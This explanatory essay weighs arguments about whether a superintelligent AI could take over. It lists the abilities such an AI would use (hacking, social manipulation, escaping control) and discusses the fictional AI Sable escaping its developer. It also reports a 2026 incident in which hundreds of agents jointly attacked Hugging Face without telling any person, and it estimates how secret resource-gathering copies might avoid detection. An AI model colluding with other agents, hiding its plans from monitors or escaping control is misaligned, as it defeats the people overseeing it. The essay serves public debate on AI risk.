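Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from the 2014 reading group on his book, summarises them. The last column of this table gives ways an AI might make up for lacking each ability.

| Ability | What the AI could use it for | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Gaining the other abilities | Persuading or paying human researchers to do it |
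| Strategy | Reaching distant goals despite opposition | Improving itself until it plans well |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping control | Using skill at AI research to build social skills |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computers | Buying tools or passwords from criminals |
| Technology research | Making weapons and surveillance systems | Funding laboratories |
| Earning money | Paying for everything else | Stealing it |

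An AI that was good only at hacking could steal money and use it to hire AI researchers to improve its social skills. But Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A very good hacker would fall far short of that. It would have to buy each of the other abilities from people who might ask questions, and it might struggle with simple practical steps, as Mythos 5 did when registering an email address.

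The reading group also considered an AI that could only trade shares. One participant feared that it would acquire much of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would shut the stock markets before letting one trader dominate them, and would then trade on paper and in person. If an advantage depends on an institution, people can remove it by closing the institution, but they have to notice the problem first.

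Defenders of the argument often cite the human record. Lions are stronger and faster than people, yet people keep lions in zoos. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) concedes that a person alone among a pack of lions with nothing to build tools from would soon die. He argues that a superintelligence would be better placed because it would have all of human civilisation to work with. His example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design on an internet forum. AI Frontiers mentions a language model with an account on X that acquired more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its audience for money.

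These cases show that a person or program can become rich by communicating through text. But they are rare successes among many attempts, and neither Nakamoto nor the language model had opponents determined to stop them.

Another problem with the comparison to lions is that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we have but couldn't have built a zoo. Most of our power over lions comes from knowledge and tools that people accumulated later. The computer scientist Ernest Davis adds that animals' brains grew over a long earlier period without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

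But even with only stone tools, clothing and fire, humans spread across the planet as chimpanzees never did. An AI would also start with much of what people have written down since, and could copy anything it learned to other systems. If accumulated knowledge is the source of human power, an AI would be unusually well equipped to gain power the same way.

Another of the book's comparisons is a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army's soldiers are no cleverer than the cavalrymen, but they would win easily because they have better weapons, which millions of people spent two centuries developing. The comparison therefore supports the third premise only if a machine could make similar progress quickly.

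Kelly doubts that it could. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Living cells grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take days, months or years. Simulations can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers then have to check them against reality.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travelling by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so the trip is only 2.5 times as fast. They argue that a clever enough system could also shorten the remaining hour. It could learn more from old data, run many quick tests at once, or build a device that would work whichever of its ten best theories was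 correct.

They cite the Human Genome Project, whose researchers used improved methods and equipment to map most of the genome in the project's last two years. But the whole project still took 13 years, only two fewer than planned. Better methods can make a late stage very fast while the project as a whole remains slow, and a machine that needed new weapons would have to stay hidden through the slow stages too.

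### Could people stop it in time?

Kraus lists several points at which people could have stopped Sable. Galvanic could have taken it as a warning when Sable began thinking in a language nobody understood, and could have guarded the weights better. Laboratories could have been harder to infiltrate. Cheap, fast AI models could have read everything Sable wrote and looked for signs of a plot.

He also complains that Galvanic does no real safety testing. That is a little unfair, because in the passages AI in Context reproduces, Galvanic has tried half a dozen methods for preventing escape on earlier models. The methods fail because Sable thinks differently from those models. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that real safety methods would fail for a similar reason, since developers can safely test them only on an AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but then have to rely on them with one that could.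 Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

Kraus replies that they never establish why there should be such a clean break. If AI improves in small steps, each generation could provide lessons for the next. OpenAI, for example, improved its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. But the agents in that incident left readable records of what they were doing, so the lesson may not apply to a system that hides its plans well.

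Kraus thinks there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and that many of them might help people resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those agents either, so they might cooperate with one another and exclude people. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their view, since about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined it, a few refused, and none told a person. But Hugging Face detected the attack largely with its own AI tools, which had no part in the plan. Defenders may be better off with AI from several developers than with many copies of the model they are watching.

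Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in limits outside the machine. They think the risks of AI arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene. A machine can't remove these limits by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and that controlling it this way doesn't seem particularly hard.

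The Hugging Face incident is a problem for this view, because the agents did their damage during development, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, raises another objection, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI won't necessarily go on behaving like earlier technologies. In the alternative opening that ends on an ordinary Tuesday, for example, there are years of manageable trouble before a takeover becomes possible.

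Neither side has won the argument. In May, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still treated "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

Kraus also objects that the story assumes people will approach superintelligence unaware of its dangers. Sable's world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody there suspects that an AI caused the plague. People in 2026 are more alert, since members of Congress have proposed regulating or banning superintelligence, although none of their bills has become law.

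### What carries over from chess

Yudkowsky and Soares return to chess at the end of the story. You can't predict which moves Stockfish will play against you, but "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call." They think the same is true of a contest between humanity and a superintelligence.

Part of this does carry over. A chess player who sees three threats can still lose to a fourth. Similarly, finding a flaw in Sable's virus plan does not show that people would be safe. If a capable opponent has many possible plans, people can't rely on having thought of them all.

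But predicting the winner is easy in chess because Stockfish has a long record of results and both sides start with the same pieces. Humanity has never faced a superintelligence, and humans would start with nearly all the power stations, chip factories and soldiers. Leela's games without a rook or a knight show that skill can make up for a large handicap, but also that the handicap greatly reduces the stronger player's chances. Nobody knows how large a handicap it would be for a superintelligence to start without control of an electricity grid.

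Outside a chess game, people can also get help, change the rules or refuse to play. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to refuse, through a treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop any research that could lead to superintelligence.

Other differences favour the machine. A chess player knows the game has started and sees every move, whereas Sable's victims don't know they have an opponent. Chess players take turns, while a fast machine could act thousands of times before a committee met. It could also wait until its position was strong before doing anything hostile. A player who loses to Stockfish can study the game and try again, but humans could not try again if they were extinct.

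Stockfish's record is therefore good evidence about a contest in which the machine already has comparable resources and freedom to act. The chess analogy assumes that a superintelligence would get these, but the third and fourth premises have to establish that it would.

### A vast lead or a modest one

AI Frontiers reports that, in the book's story, even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" could outcompete people, because it could copy itself almost instantly and work around the clock. AI in Context's video retelling of Sable's story also makes the AI more like today's systems. The AI reasons in words and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. The premises require different things of such a system than of a true superintelligence.

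| Premise | Vast general superiority | Modest lead, many copies, wide access |
|---|---|---|
| It plans better | Requires large gains in nearly every domain, probably through self-improvement | Requires roughly the ability of a very capable person |
| Its aims conflict with ours | Does not depend on ability | Does not depend on ability, but the copies must cooperate |
| It gains resources | Could invent technology that people lack | Has to earn, steal or borrow what people already have |
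| People can't stop it | Might hold even if people were watching closely | Holds only if people notice late or fail to act |

The doubts about self-improvement and superhuman forecasting mainly affect the first column of requirements. Someone could accept all these doubts and still worry about the second column, where the machine relies on ordinary methods and poor security.

But having many copies makes secrecy harder. Suppose that 1,000 copies are secretly gathering resources and that each has a 1% chance of being caught in a given month. The chance that none is caught that month is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about one in 23,000. The real odds would be better for the machine if the copies learned from one another's mistakes, and worse if investigators could use one discovery to find the rest.

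Catching one copy would help only if people understood what they had found. OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs of trouble with their agents in May 2026, but the attack on Hugging Face still happened in July.
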